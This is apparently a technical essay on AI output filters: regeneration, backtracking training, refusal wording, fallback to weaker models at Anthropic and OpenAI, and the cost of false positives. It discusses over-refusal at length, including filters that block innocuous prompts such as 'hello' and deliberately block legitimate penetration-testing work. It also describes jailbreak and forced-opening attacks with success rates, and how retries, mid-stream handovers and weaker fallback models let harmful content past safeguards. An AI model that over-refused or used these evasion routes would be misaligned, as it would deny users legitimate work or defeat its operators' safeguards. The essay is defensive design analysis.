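Safe-completion training changes what the model tends to write, but it doesn't block unsafe answers from reaching the user. The reviewers still rated about one in ten of the safe-completion models' answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. The prompts were much riskier than ordinary traffic, but they resemble the conversations operators install filters for. A filter can also enforce a fixed limit where the training reward allows borderline details, and an operator can change the filter's threshold without retraining the model.

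The training may make it harder for the filter to tell safe responses from harmful ones. A refusal is easy to distinguish from a set of instructions, but a careful overview of a dangerous subject shares much of its vocabulary with the instructions it leaves out. A classifier that has learned to treat any engagement with a dangerous request as harmful will flag many safe completions. Operators that switch to a model trained this way should therefore retest their filter on partial answers.

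The filter can also send a flagged draft back to the model with a note on which part violated the policy, and the model can then write a partial answer.

### Regenerating the response

In regeneration, a model replaces some or all of the draft. This suits an answer that went wrong by accident, when the user's purpose doesn't depend on the flagged material, as with the novelist's scene. The user waits longer because the system has to hold the draft back until the replacement is ready.

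A system that rewrites the response also has to choose where to restart. Keeping everything before the flagged sentence saves time, but if the opening already commits the model to complying, the system should regenerate the whole response.

The replacement is new text, and the filter has to check it as strictly as the first draft. Each check is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an attacker has found a prompt that always produces harmful drafts, and the filter misses 5% of them. If the system keeps trying until a draft passes, the chance that it releases a harmful one within $k$ attempts is

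$$1 - 0.95^k$$

The risk that the filter misses at least one bad draft is 5% for one attempt, 14% for three and 40% for ten. These figures assume that the filter's misses are independent. If the drafts are very similar, the filter will probably flag them all, so the risk will grow more slowly, but the retries will be a waste of time.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, provide some evidence that retries help less than one might expect. They gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, ordinary safety training and sampled one answer to each of 1,033 harmful prompts. A classifier rated 14.4% of the answers unsafe. If attempts were independent, two answers to the same prompt would both be unsafe about 2.1% of the time. The actual rate was above 2.8%, which was the rate for single answers from a model they had trained to backtrack. Unsafe answers therefore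 cluster on particular prompts, and a retry after an unsafe answer is more likely to be unsafe than a first attempt is.

One or two retries is a reasonable limit, after which the system should halt and show a notice. The limit should apply to the conversation as well as the request, because a user can press "try again" as often as the application allows. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the prompts, compared with 16% for the backtracking model.

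### Teaching a model to start again

Backtracking builds regeneration into the model. Zhang and colleagues add a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When its response turns unsafe, the model can write this token and then start the response over.

Training starts with a prompt $x$, a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$. The researchers cut the unsafe response short at random points until Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier, rates the fragment unsafe. The model then learns to follow that fragment with the reset token and the safe response. Training minimizes

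$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x,\, \text{prefix}(y^-))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big]$$

The first term rewards recovery from an unsafe opening, and the second rewards a safe answer to the prompt alone. The unsafe opening appears only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

After this stage alone, the Llama model used the reset token in only 0.2% of its responses to the test prompts. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In some pairs, the better response starts unsafely, resets and gives a safe answer, while the worse one is the complete unsafe answer. In others, the better response is an uninterrupted safe answer, while the worse one abandons a safe answer for an unsafe one. After this training, the model reset in 49.9% of its responses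 to the test prompts.

The abstract reports that unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B fell from 6.1% to 1.5%. The results table, however, gives 5.2% for the same model trained on the same data without backtracking, and lists 6.1% for a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, with backtracking. The fall was therefore probably from 5.2% to 1.5%, or from about 54 unsafe responses to about 15, which is still a large improvement. Llama Guard 2 both helped to select the training data and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned what that classifier labels as safe.

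Backtracking also helped when the researchers forced the model to begin with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that." This attack worked on 85% of prompts without backtracking and on 2.6% with it. Another attack, which imitates handwritten jailbreaks, still succeeded 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their models is robust enough against attackers.

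While the model writes the second response, the discarded text stays in its context, which may help it avoid the same mistake. When the response is complete, the service removes everything up to and including the reset token and returns the rest. A reset can't remove text that has already streamed to the user, so a streaming application would show the unsafe opening followed by a safe answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model resets after a single word. A short buffer would hide that word, but a later reset could come after the buffer has released the unsafe text.

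On the test prompts, users would wait about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system would produce about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Many of the resets were unnecessary because the model had begun a safe response. An operator can make the reset token slightly less likely. This change removed most of the delay and kept a similar level of safety. In tests unrelated to safety, the model almost never reset.

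Backtracking is a behavior trained into the model, so a separate filter still has to check the final response. A service could also use a reset as a filtering signal and send a prewritten refusal instead of the model's second attempt, as Zhang and colleagues suggest in a footnote.

### Does recovery beat blocking?

Regeneration and backtracking are based on the assumption that a new answer is better than none. Pandya and colleagues tested this assumption for agents by running their recovery guardrail, ReGuard, in three simulated tasks. ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model.

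In the driving task, the agent reads a description of the road and steers left, right or straight ahead to get past two obstacles. In the shopping task, it can remove up to five items to bring a cart under \$50 before checkout. In the advice task, ReGuard gives advice when a simulated driver, played by another language model, is about to make an unsafe move. One version of this driver follows only advice that sounds urgent.

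| Task | Compared with | Success in comparison | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Driving | A guardrail that knows the car's exact state | 85.2% | 77.3% |
| Shopping | Llama-3.2-1B without the fine-tuning | 5 of 8 carts | 7 of 8 carts |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 7 of 8 carts | 7 of 8 carts |
| Advice | The driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
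| Advice, urgent only | The driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

The driving result is strong. ReGuard did nearly twice as well as the best general-purpose model in the test and came close to a guardrail with perfect information. It failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 59.4% for GPT-5. The shopping result is based on eight carts and shows no advantage over GPT-4o. In the advice task, the researchers put the correct move into ReGuard's prompt, so the task tested how well it could persuade a driver, not how well it could judge the road.

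Pandya and colleagues compared recovery with blocking only in the driving task. They trained a monitor modelled on Llama Guard to recognize a move that would cause an immediate crash, and it ended the run when it detected one. ReGuard completed more runs than this monitor, but the monitor had the lowest failure rate of all. They say the monitor "cheats" because it switches off the simulation before the crash happens. The simulated car moves at a constant speed and has no brakes, so it could not have stopped.

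The experiment therefore supports recovery where stopping isn't possible. When ReGuard did all the steering, it succeeded about 4.1 times as often as it failed. If the car could always pull over safely, letting ReGuard continue would be better only if a crash were less than about four times as bad as arriving is good, and most people would consider a crash far worse than that.

Adding a recovery policy to the blocking monitor did not substantially raise its success rate, even when the policy drove well on its own, because the monitor checked only one move ahead and triggered the policy too late. An output filter can have the same problem if it triggers a rewrite after the user has read most of the dangerous text.

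### When a wrong rewrite is worse than no answer

For text, stopping is usually possible, and the comparison depends on how often the rewrite is wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that a rewrite is harmfully wrong, $B$ the benefit of a good rewrite over no answer, and $C$ the damage from a wrong one. Rewriting is better than sending nothing when

$$(1-q)\,B > q\,C$$

If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the rewrite has to be right more than 99% of the time to do more good than harm on average.

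Rewriting a response can be riskier than refusing when details must be exact. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the filter flags the dose, and a model replaces it with a different, plausible one. If the system had refused, the parent would probably have read the packet or called a pharmacist, but the rewritten answer removes the reason to check. Much the same is true of a contract clause or a quotation, because the reader relies on the exact words. A rewritten program may run without errors but do something its user didn't ask for. In such cases, the system should refuse, or remove the passage and mark the gap if the rest is still safe to use. It shouldn't write a substitute unless something more reliable than the same model can check it.

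In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate AI answers to 18 general questions. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. An operator that tunes its filter to maximize user satisfaction could therefore end up favoring false rewrites over refusals.

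### Refusing, and what to say

A filter should refuse when no part of the request is safe to answer, when retries have run out, or when a wrong rewrite would be too dangerous. A refusal needs only a message, but the wording affects how people react.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot responses from 480 participants. Each participant read a question and an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious, and then saw a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information, a partial answer or a full answer. Flat refusals scored worst. Partial answers scored lower than full answers on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, but the drop was less than half as large as for flat refusals. Refusals with a reason or related information fell in between.

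These results don't show that operators should copy those partial answers. The researchers defined them as deliberately vague answers that don't admit to leaving anything out, so using them means rewriting the response without telling the user. The questions were also mild, such as how vaccines work, and participants were playing a role. They preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious, so the ratings measure how pleasant a response is to receive and are little evidence of whether it is safe. A partial answer that states what it omits, as GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnic question did, would be more honest, though it might score lower.

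Giving a reason for a refusal helps less when refusals are frequent. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, some participants saw two refusals in 18 answers and others saw four. With two refusals, a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, and people may react differently to a safety reason, which can sound like an accusation. Even so, the result suggests that an operator whose filter refuses too often should fix the filter before working on the wording of its refusals.

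According to research reviewed in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), reactions to a refusal also depend on its tone and content. Few studies have looked at refusals written for a particular field, so an operator of a writing assistant has to test its wording on writers.

An application can tell the user why a request was refused only if it knows the reason. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin each refusal with a token for its category, such as a safety problem or an incomplete question, which the application can use to choose a suitable message. The operator can also set how probable the token must be before the model refuses, without retraining the model. If this threshold is too high, the model may answer questions it should refuse. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model points out that H. G.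 Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but invents a date for Orwell when it is high.

A good message says what the system won't provide, gives the general reason and offers an alternative. For the novelist, it could read: "I can't include working attack code in this scene. I can finish it with the code kept off the page. If you think this is a mistake, you can report it here." The wording should focus on the request rather than the person, because the filter can't identify who is asking. The message shouldn't quote the words that triggered the flag or show the score, since an attacker could use either to adjust the next attempt. People in crisis need a different message, prepared in advance with expert help.

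A fixed message for each category is as dependable as the prewritten crisis message, but it can't offer to finish a particular scene. A model that writes a new message for each request can make that offer, but it may repeat some of the dangerous detail when it explains what it left out. The filter therefore has to check generated refusals too, and the system needs a fixed message to send if the filter flags one.

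## Handing the request to another model

Falling back to a less capable model can give a legitimate user an answer, which even a well-worded refusal does not. Whether the fallback is safe depends on what made the request dangerous and how much of the first model's work reaches the second.

### Why a weaker model can be a safe state

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that hand flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave "uplift" as the reason, meaning help in causing serious harm that a malicious person couldn't have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine. Opus 4.8 was already on general release, so an attacker whose request is handed to it gets nothing they couldn't have got by asking it directly. A student whose harmless question about cell biology is flagged still gets a good answer.

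Anthropic also hands distillation requests to an older model. Distillation means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers, and the older model's answers are less useful for that.

Fallback rules differ between models because the danger depends on the model as well as the subject. According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but not questions about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in those fields.

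The choice between fallback and refusal can be written as a comparison. Let $m$ be the share of flagged requests that are malicious, and $B$ the benefit of the weaker model's answer to a legitimate user. Let $c$ be the chance that the weaker model gives a malicious user what they want, and $H$ the harm this adds beyond what that user could do anyway. Fallback is better than refusing when

$$(1-m)\,B > m\,c\,H$$

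If one flagged request in ten is malicious and the weaker model complies with half of those, fallback is better as long as $H$ is less than 18 times $B$. When the public can already use the weaker model, $H$ is close to zero. A company that falls back to a private model can't assume this and has to estimate $H$.

### When a weaker model is no safer

Some content is harmful whichever model writes it. If a customer's card number is in the conversation, a weak model can repeat it as easily as a strong one, and a threatening letter takes little skill to write. In these cases the service should refuse or redact. Fallback is also a poor choice for someone in a suicidal crisis, because a weaker model may be more likely to misjudge the situation.

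The weaker model can also be easier to misuse. In a test by one of Anthropic's outside testers, Fable 5 with its safeguards complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the tester applied 30 public jailbreak techniques. The tester rated these safeguards more robust than those of Opus 4.8, so fallback sends the most suspicious requests to a model with weaker defenses.

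If the fallback model writes a phishing email, that hardly affects Anthropic's argument about uplift, since an attacker could have gone straight to Opus 4.8. It matters more to a bank whose chatbot runs on Fable 5, because the email appears in the bank's own product. Developers should therefore test a fallback model's safeguards and not assume that an older model is safer. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6, for example, has no safeguards that block cyber requests.

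### Anthropic's procedure

In a November 2026 copy of its documentation, Anthropic describes a handover that takes place within a single API call:

1. The developer includes a `fallbacks` setting in the request. The value "default" leaves the choice of model to Anthropic, or the developer can list up to three models.
2. A classifier flags the exchange and usually reports a category, such as "cyber" or "bio".
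3. In default mode, the category determines which model comes next. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and the refusal then stands.
4. The second model runs the request.
5. The response names the model that answered. It also contains a `fallback` block, which marks the point of the handover and gives the category.

One category without a recommended fallback is requests for the model's internal reasoning. A developer can trigger it by accident by asking for output with a field called "reasoning". Anthropic advises changing the prompt in that case, because the developer can fix the cause.

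Only a classifier's decision starts a fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded or returns a server error, the developer receives the error, so outages need separate handling.

Naming the models gives the developer more control, because the default routing can change whenever Anthropic revises its recommendations. A company that has tested one fallback model on its own traffic may prefer to keep it. But each named model must support every feature the request uses. If one does not, the API, with few exceptions, rejects the request at the start, so adding a fallback can break a request that would have worked without one.

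If the first fallback model also declines, the API tries the next on the list. If they all decline, the developer receives the last refusal. As with repeated regeneration, a long chain gives a malicious user more chances to get a harmful answer. A request that two models have declined is also more likely to be harmful than one that a single classifier flagged. One fallback model is probably enough for most applications.

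This procedure isn't available for requests to the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 or for batches, which are sets of requests that a developer submits together. Developers have to resend those requests to another model themselves, although Anthropic supplies code that automates this for individual requests.

### A handover in the middle of an answer

The handover works differently depending on when the classifier acts and whether the application streams.

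| | Before any output | Part-way through a stream | Part-way through, without streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the second model receives | the request | the request and the text so far | the request |
| What the user receives | one answer from the second model | the first model's text, then the second's | one answer from the second model |
| Which model the start of the reply names | the second | the first | the second |

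If the classifier stops the first model before the user sees any text, the user waits longer for the first word because the declined attempt comes first, but the second model writes the whole answer. Without streaming, the result is the same even if the classifier acts late, because the API drops the partial text.

When a response is streamed, the second model continues from the text the first has already written. This is an exception to Anthropic's advice to discard partial output after a refusal, and the text also stays in the conversation for the next turn. In the earlier novelist example, Opus 4.8 would receive two harmless paragraphs and the first lines of working attack code. It might finish the scene without showing any more of the code, or it might complete the code.

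This weakens the argument for fallback, because the finished answer contains some of the stronger model's work. Suppose an attack has three steps. The weaker model can do the first, finding the flaw, only 5% of the time, but it succeeds at each of the others 90% of the time. On its own, it completes the attack in about 4% of attempts:

$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.04$$

If the stronger model described the flaw before the handover, the weaker model only has to complete the last two steps, and it succeeds 81% of the time.

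Anthropic limits this transfer by passing on only the text. The second model doesn't receive the first model's hidden reasoning or tool calls, so a plan that exists only in the reasoning is lost. A flaw the first model described in its answer still reaches the second model.

The opening may also make the second model more willing to comply, as the forced agreeable openings did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

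A mid-stream handover needs its own check of the prompt, the first model's text and the continuation together. A filter that checks only the continuation could approve the second half of an exploit because it looks like a short, harmless script. If the first model's text is already unacceptable, the service shouldn't send it to the second model.

A developer who manages the retry can avoid the problem. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* lets the second model either regenerate the answer from the original request or continue from the partial output, at a reduced price. Regeneration is safer, and the application can replace the text on the screen when the new answer arrives. Continuation is reasonable for a long answer whose released part has passed a separate check. To get the discount for either, the developer has to resend the original messages unchanged within five minutes.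 A developer who first edits out a dangerous passage loses the discount, though the retry still works.

### Tool calls and later turns

An agent may have written a tool call before the handover. Anthropic tells developers to remove the call from the conversation if their own program was going to run it, and to keep a call to a tool on Anthropic's servers only if it has a result.

Handing the request to another model works only if the program waits for the response to finish before running any calls in it. If the program has already run a call that it then drops, the fallback model may repeat the action unless a checkpoint records it, as after a halt.

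Subagents need their own fallback settings because the main agent's setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool. Otherwise the main agent may continue on Opus 4.8 while a subagent returns a bare refusal.

After a handover, later turns in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The service stores a hash, a short code computed from the text of the conversation so far, with the name of the model that answered. When the next request matches the hash, the service skips the first model, which would probably decline again because the flagged exchange is still in the conversation. The user can continue without resetting the conversation, which a halt would require.

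One flagged question can lower the quality of the next ten answers. An engineer who asks about an exploit and then about a database design gets both answers from the weaker model. Since the stored code depends on the conversation's text, starting a new conversation should bring the stronger model back. The routing also isn't guaranteed to last the hour, so the stronger model may return at any turn.

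Under sticky routing, later turns contain no `fallback` block, because no model declined them. An application that shows a notice only when it finds this block will tell the user about the first weaker answer but not the rest. It should instead check which model answered each turn.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists a similar option, routing prompts to "safer or less capable models", among the possible responses to unsafe activity. OpenAI used this option in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2.

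The monitors work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then rates how dangerous it is. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, reported in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the second stage caught 88.8% of the dangerous responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. False alarms should be less common in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline cases. Such low precision is easier to accept when a false alarm leads to a weaker answer instead of none.

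The system card also raises doubts about how much weaker the fallback model was. OpenAI tested both models in simulated networks, where each had to carry out a complete attack. On the 11 scenarios with results for both, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 10 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, in 7. An outside security lab, Irregular, found no such advantage on its shorter challenges:

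| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 80% |
| Evasion of defenses | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, which may explain the older model's lead. Even so, rerouting may have made little difference to an attacker with a short, self-contained task. An operator should measure the gap between its two models on the kinds of task its filter covers, because a model that ranks lower overall isn't necessarily safer in a particular field.

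OpenAI first applied the checks to whole accounts, and users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. An account-level check affects more harmless work than Anthropic's sticky routing, which applies to one conversation.

Some users didn't learn about the rerouting when it happened. OpenAI's page said that the newest test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and that other clients would do so within days. Until then, users could find the responding model's name in the request logs. In a post on the forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user wrote that the model had become slower and felt different, and that they then found GPT-5.2 in the logs. This is a single report, and the log entry doesn't give the reason for the switch, but the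 report fits OpenAI's account of the missing notices.

A silent switch can mislead users as well as annoy them. Suppose a security engineer asks the stronger model to look for flaws in a payment system, but a weaker one handles the request and finds none. Without knowing about the switch, the engineer may release the software with more confidence than the answer deserves instead of arranging another review.

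OpenAI later let users choose whether to switch models. According to its help page about GPT-5.6, some requests wait for an additional safety check. During the check, users may be able to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI promises that this control "will not silently switch models". If users wait and the response fails the check, they see the message "This content can't be shown".

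With OpenAI's API, by contrast, a developer who wants a weaker model to take over has to build that step. A November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists two consequences, an error with the code `cyber_policy` and a temporary loss of access to the model. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the error can arrive in the middle of a stream.

| Service | What happens to flagged cyber requests | How the user can find out |
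|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 with fallback | Another model usually answers | Anthropic promises to inform users, and API responses name the model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answers some of them | Request logs, and notices that reached some clients later than others |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | The response waits for a check, and the user may be able to choose a weaker model | The user makes the choice |
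| OpenAI's API, November 2026 | An error or a temporary loss of access | The developer receives an error code |

The API can only tell the developer which model answered. The developer's application still has to tell the user.

OpenAI can also restrict a user's requests without switching models. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary and applies a stricter setting to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Under that setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer, but the user keeps the stronger model for everything else. However, the protection depends on Astra's training, so a successful jailbreak would expose its full abilities, whereas a jailbreak of a weaker fallback model exposes only the weaker model's abilities. The model's name also stays the same, so a user can't detect the stricter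 setting by checking which model answered.

### Sizing the fallback model

A fallback model needs its own capacity. At Anthropic, each model has a rate limit, which caps how much a customer can send it in a given time. If the fallback model is over its limit or overloaded, the service doesn't attempt the handover and the refusal stands. This lets no harmful content through, but users with legitimate requests don't get an answer.

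Suppose an application sends 10,000 requests a minute to the stronger model and the filter flags 3% of them. The fallback model then needs to handle 300 requests a minute. If the share rises to 9%, it needs to handle 900. With $N$ requests a minute, a flagged share $f$ and a fallback limit of $K$ requests a minute, the number of users who see a refusal each minute is

$$R = \max(0,\; fN - K)$$

With a limit of 300, the rise to 9% produces 600 refusals a minute. With a limit of 900, it produces none.

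A limit set at the average of 300 flagged requests per minute is too low even without a surge. If requests are independent, the number flagged typically varies by about 17 either way, so it exceeds 300 in nearly half of all minutes. A limit of 350 would cover almost all of this variation.

Surges are harder to plan for because they affect many requests at once. A classifier update can triple the share of requests that are flagged overnight. After news of a serious software flaw, thousands of engineers can ask about the same exploit, and they would then get refusals when they most need help. An attacker could also use up the fallback model's limit by sending flagged requests. An operator can prevent this by capping how many each user may send.

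Sticky routing adds load. If two more turns follow each newly flagged request within the hour, the fallback model receives 900 requests a minute on an ordinary day and 2,700 during the surge. An operator should therefore set the limit based on all the requests that reach the fallback model, including later turns that no classifier flagged. If the limit also counts tokens, long conversations use it up faster than short ones. Falling back doesn't free capacity on the stronger model, because a declined attempt still counts toward that model's limit.

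A chain of fallback models is unlikely to solve the problem, because adding a second fallback model doesn't appear to add capacity. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service tries the next model when one declines, but when a model is over its limit, the service returns the refusal instead of trying the next one.

The application can queue the excess requests and retry them later, but only if the fallback model has spare capacity after the surge. Suppose the limit is 600 requests per minute and the load is 900 per minute for five minutes. The queue grows to 1,500 requests, then clears in another five minutes if the load returns to 300 per minute. If the limit were 300 per minute, ordinary traffic would use all the capacity and the queue would never clear.

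When Anthropic's API skips a handover because the fallback model is busy, the refusal can include the name of a model to retry directly. The application can use that name to recognize the situation and tell the user that the service is busy, as it would during a filter outage, instead of showing a refusal.

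## Counting the cost of blocked answers and setting the threshold

A stricter filter stops more harmful text, but it also blocks or weakens more legitimate answers. To decide how strict to be, an operator has to know how much harm the false positives do, which users they affect, and how much harm the filter prevents.

### Responses, sessions and people

The simplest measure is the false positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that the filter flags. A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but a user faces that risk again with every exchange. If the rate is $f$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in $n$ responses is

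$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a false flag interrupts 4.9% of sessions with 50 exchanges and 39% of agent runs that call the model 500 times. To interrupt only 1% of those agent runs, the rate would have to be about 0.002%, which is 50 times lower.

Real errors tend to cluster, because whatever misled the classifier, such as technical vocabulary, usually comes up again in the same conversation and in the same person's later work. Suppose 1% of a service's users are toxicologists, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of the responses they receive and none of anyone else's. If everyone uses the service equally, the overall false-flag rate is still 0.1%. Only about 1% of all 50-exchange sessions now contain a false flag, fewer than with independent errors. But more than 99% of the toxicologists' sessions contain one, which makes the service nearly useless to them.

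An operator should track the share of acceptable responses flagged and the share of legitimate sessions with at least one false flag, and break both down by user group, such as by subject, language or application. It should count fallback answers separately, because they are usable but may be weaker. For agents, the share of tasks that finish is more informative than the share of calls that succeed, because a false flag on call 490 can waste the previous 489.

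Some flags are correct, so counting flags doesn't give any of these figures. People have to review a random sample. If they judge 360 of 400 sampled flags to be mistakes, the true share is probably between 87% and 93%, which is precise enough to estimate the total number of mistakes.

### When harm is rare, most flags are mistakes

If 100 of a million responses are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful responses flags 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable responses, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct.

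The same filter's flags are correct far more often on riskier traffic. If 1% of the responses are harmful, it makes 9,500 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 91% are correct. A single flag on an ordinary account is therefore weak evidence against the user, and suspending the account over it would usually punish someone innocent.

A filter can be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. If one harmful response does as much damage as losing 1,000 good answers, the 95 correct flags prevent as much damage as losing 95,000 good answers, while the false flags block only 1,000. Making the filter stricter may still be a bad idea, because that depends on how many more harmful responses and good answers it would block, not on its average performance. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% loses another 1,000 good answers per million responses, so the stricter setting has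 to catch at least one more harmful response per million to break even.

### What Anthropic measured in ordinary traffic

When Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers on traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, which they had tuned for robustness, refused substantially more. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.38% with the 0.05% flag rate of their final system, a reduction of almost 90%. But they also list refusal rates for the other systems they built, and those figures suggest a smaller improvement:

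| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The first row shows their own version of the 2025 design. Compared with that version, the final system cut refusals by only about a third. The rest of the fall from 0.38% may come from different thresholds, training data or traffic.

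The final system also refused more traffic than the two systems before it. It had the lowest vulnerability rate, but only one vulnerability was found in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system needed 3.5% of the computation of the separate classifiers, compared with 27.8% for the two exchange classifiers in sequence.

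These percentages include correct refusals, so they set an upper limit on the false positive rate. If every refusal were a mistake and the mistakes were independent, a refusal rate of 0.38% would interrupt 17% of 50-exchange sessions and 85% of 500-call agent runs. At 0.05%, the figures would be 2.5% and 22%.

The paper also mentions a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers chose this rate as a target and adjusted their thresholds until the classifiers met it. The first two systems in the table both met this target, yet one refused about twice as much production traffic as the other. An operator who sets a threshold on public data should therefore expect a different rate on its own traffic.

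Setting filters to the same flag rate on general conversations can also hide differences between groups of users. When the probe and the separate classifiers were each set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The operator of a laboratory assistant should set the filter's threshold using questions from scientists, even if a public dataset is easier to get.

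### Fable 5's trigger rate and the people behind it

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure comes from early data and includes both correct and mistaken triggers. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The 5% figure is a share of sessions, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05%, which is a share of queries. If triggers are independent, a 5% session rate corresponds to about 0.5% of exchanges when sessions have ten exchanges each, and about 0.1% when they have 50. Fable 5's filters also covered more subjects, including cybersecurity and most of biology.

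The average was of little use to biologists because Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist who tested the model was switched to a weaker one when he asked "What is protein?" The same question got a normal answer a day later.

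Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter switched models on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. In one session he had typed only "hello". His bug report, quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, ruled out project files and tool calls as the cause. The model's memory of him may have been the cause. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of the user. If that memory described his work on disease, a greeting could have been enough to trigger the filter, but this is a guess. His report shows that errors can cluster on one account.

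People published these individual cases because they were striking, so we can't estimate a rate from them. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes developers and researchers who had already objected to false positives from the classifier on a model before Fable 5.

### Errors and deliberate blocks

Some of the blocks that users complain about are not errors by the operator's definition. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories for Fable 5:

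| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, hiding an attack from security software | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, log analysis, secure coding | allow |

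Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. When Fable 5 declines to help one of them, the filter has followed its policy, so Anthropic doesn't count the block as a false positive, even though the tester has lost a legitimate answer. An operator that reports only false positives will leave this loss out, so it should also publish how often the filter blocks legitimate work on purpose.

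Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for a range of requests that the filter blocks although they are probably harmless. These blocks fall between errors and deliberate blocks. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. As a result, small jailbreaks mostly reach material inside the margin rather than anything dangerous.

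The margin grew again in June. After researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

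It isn't obvious that this was a good trade. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique prevented little additional harm. But the model had been unavailable for more than two weeks, and if the stricter filter helped end the suspension, users gained far more answers than they lost.

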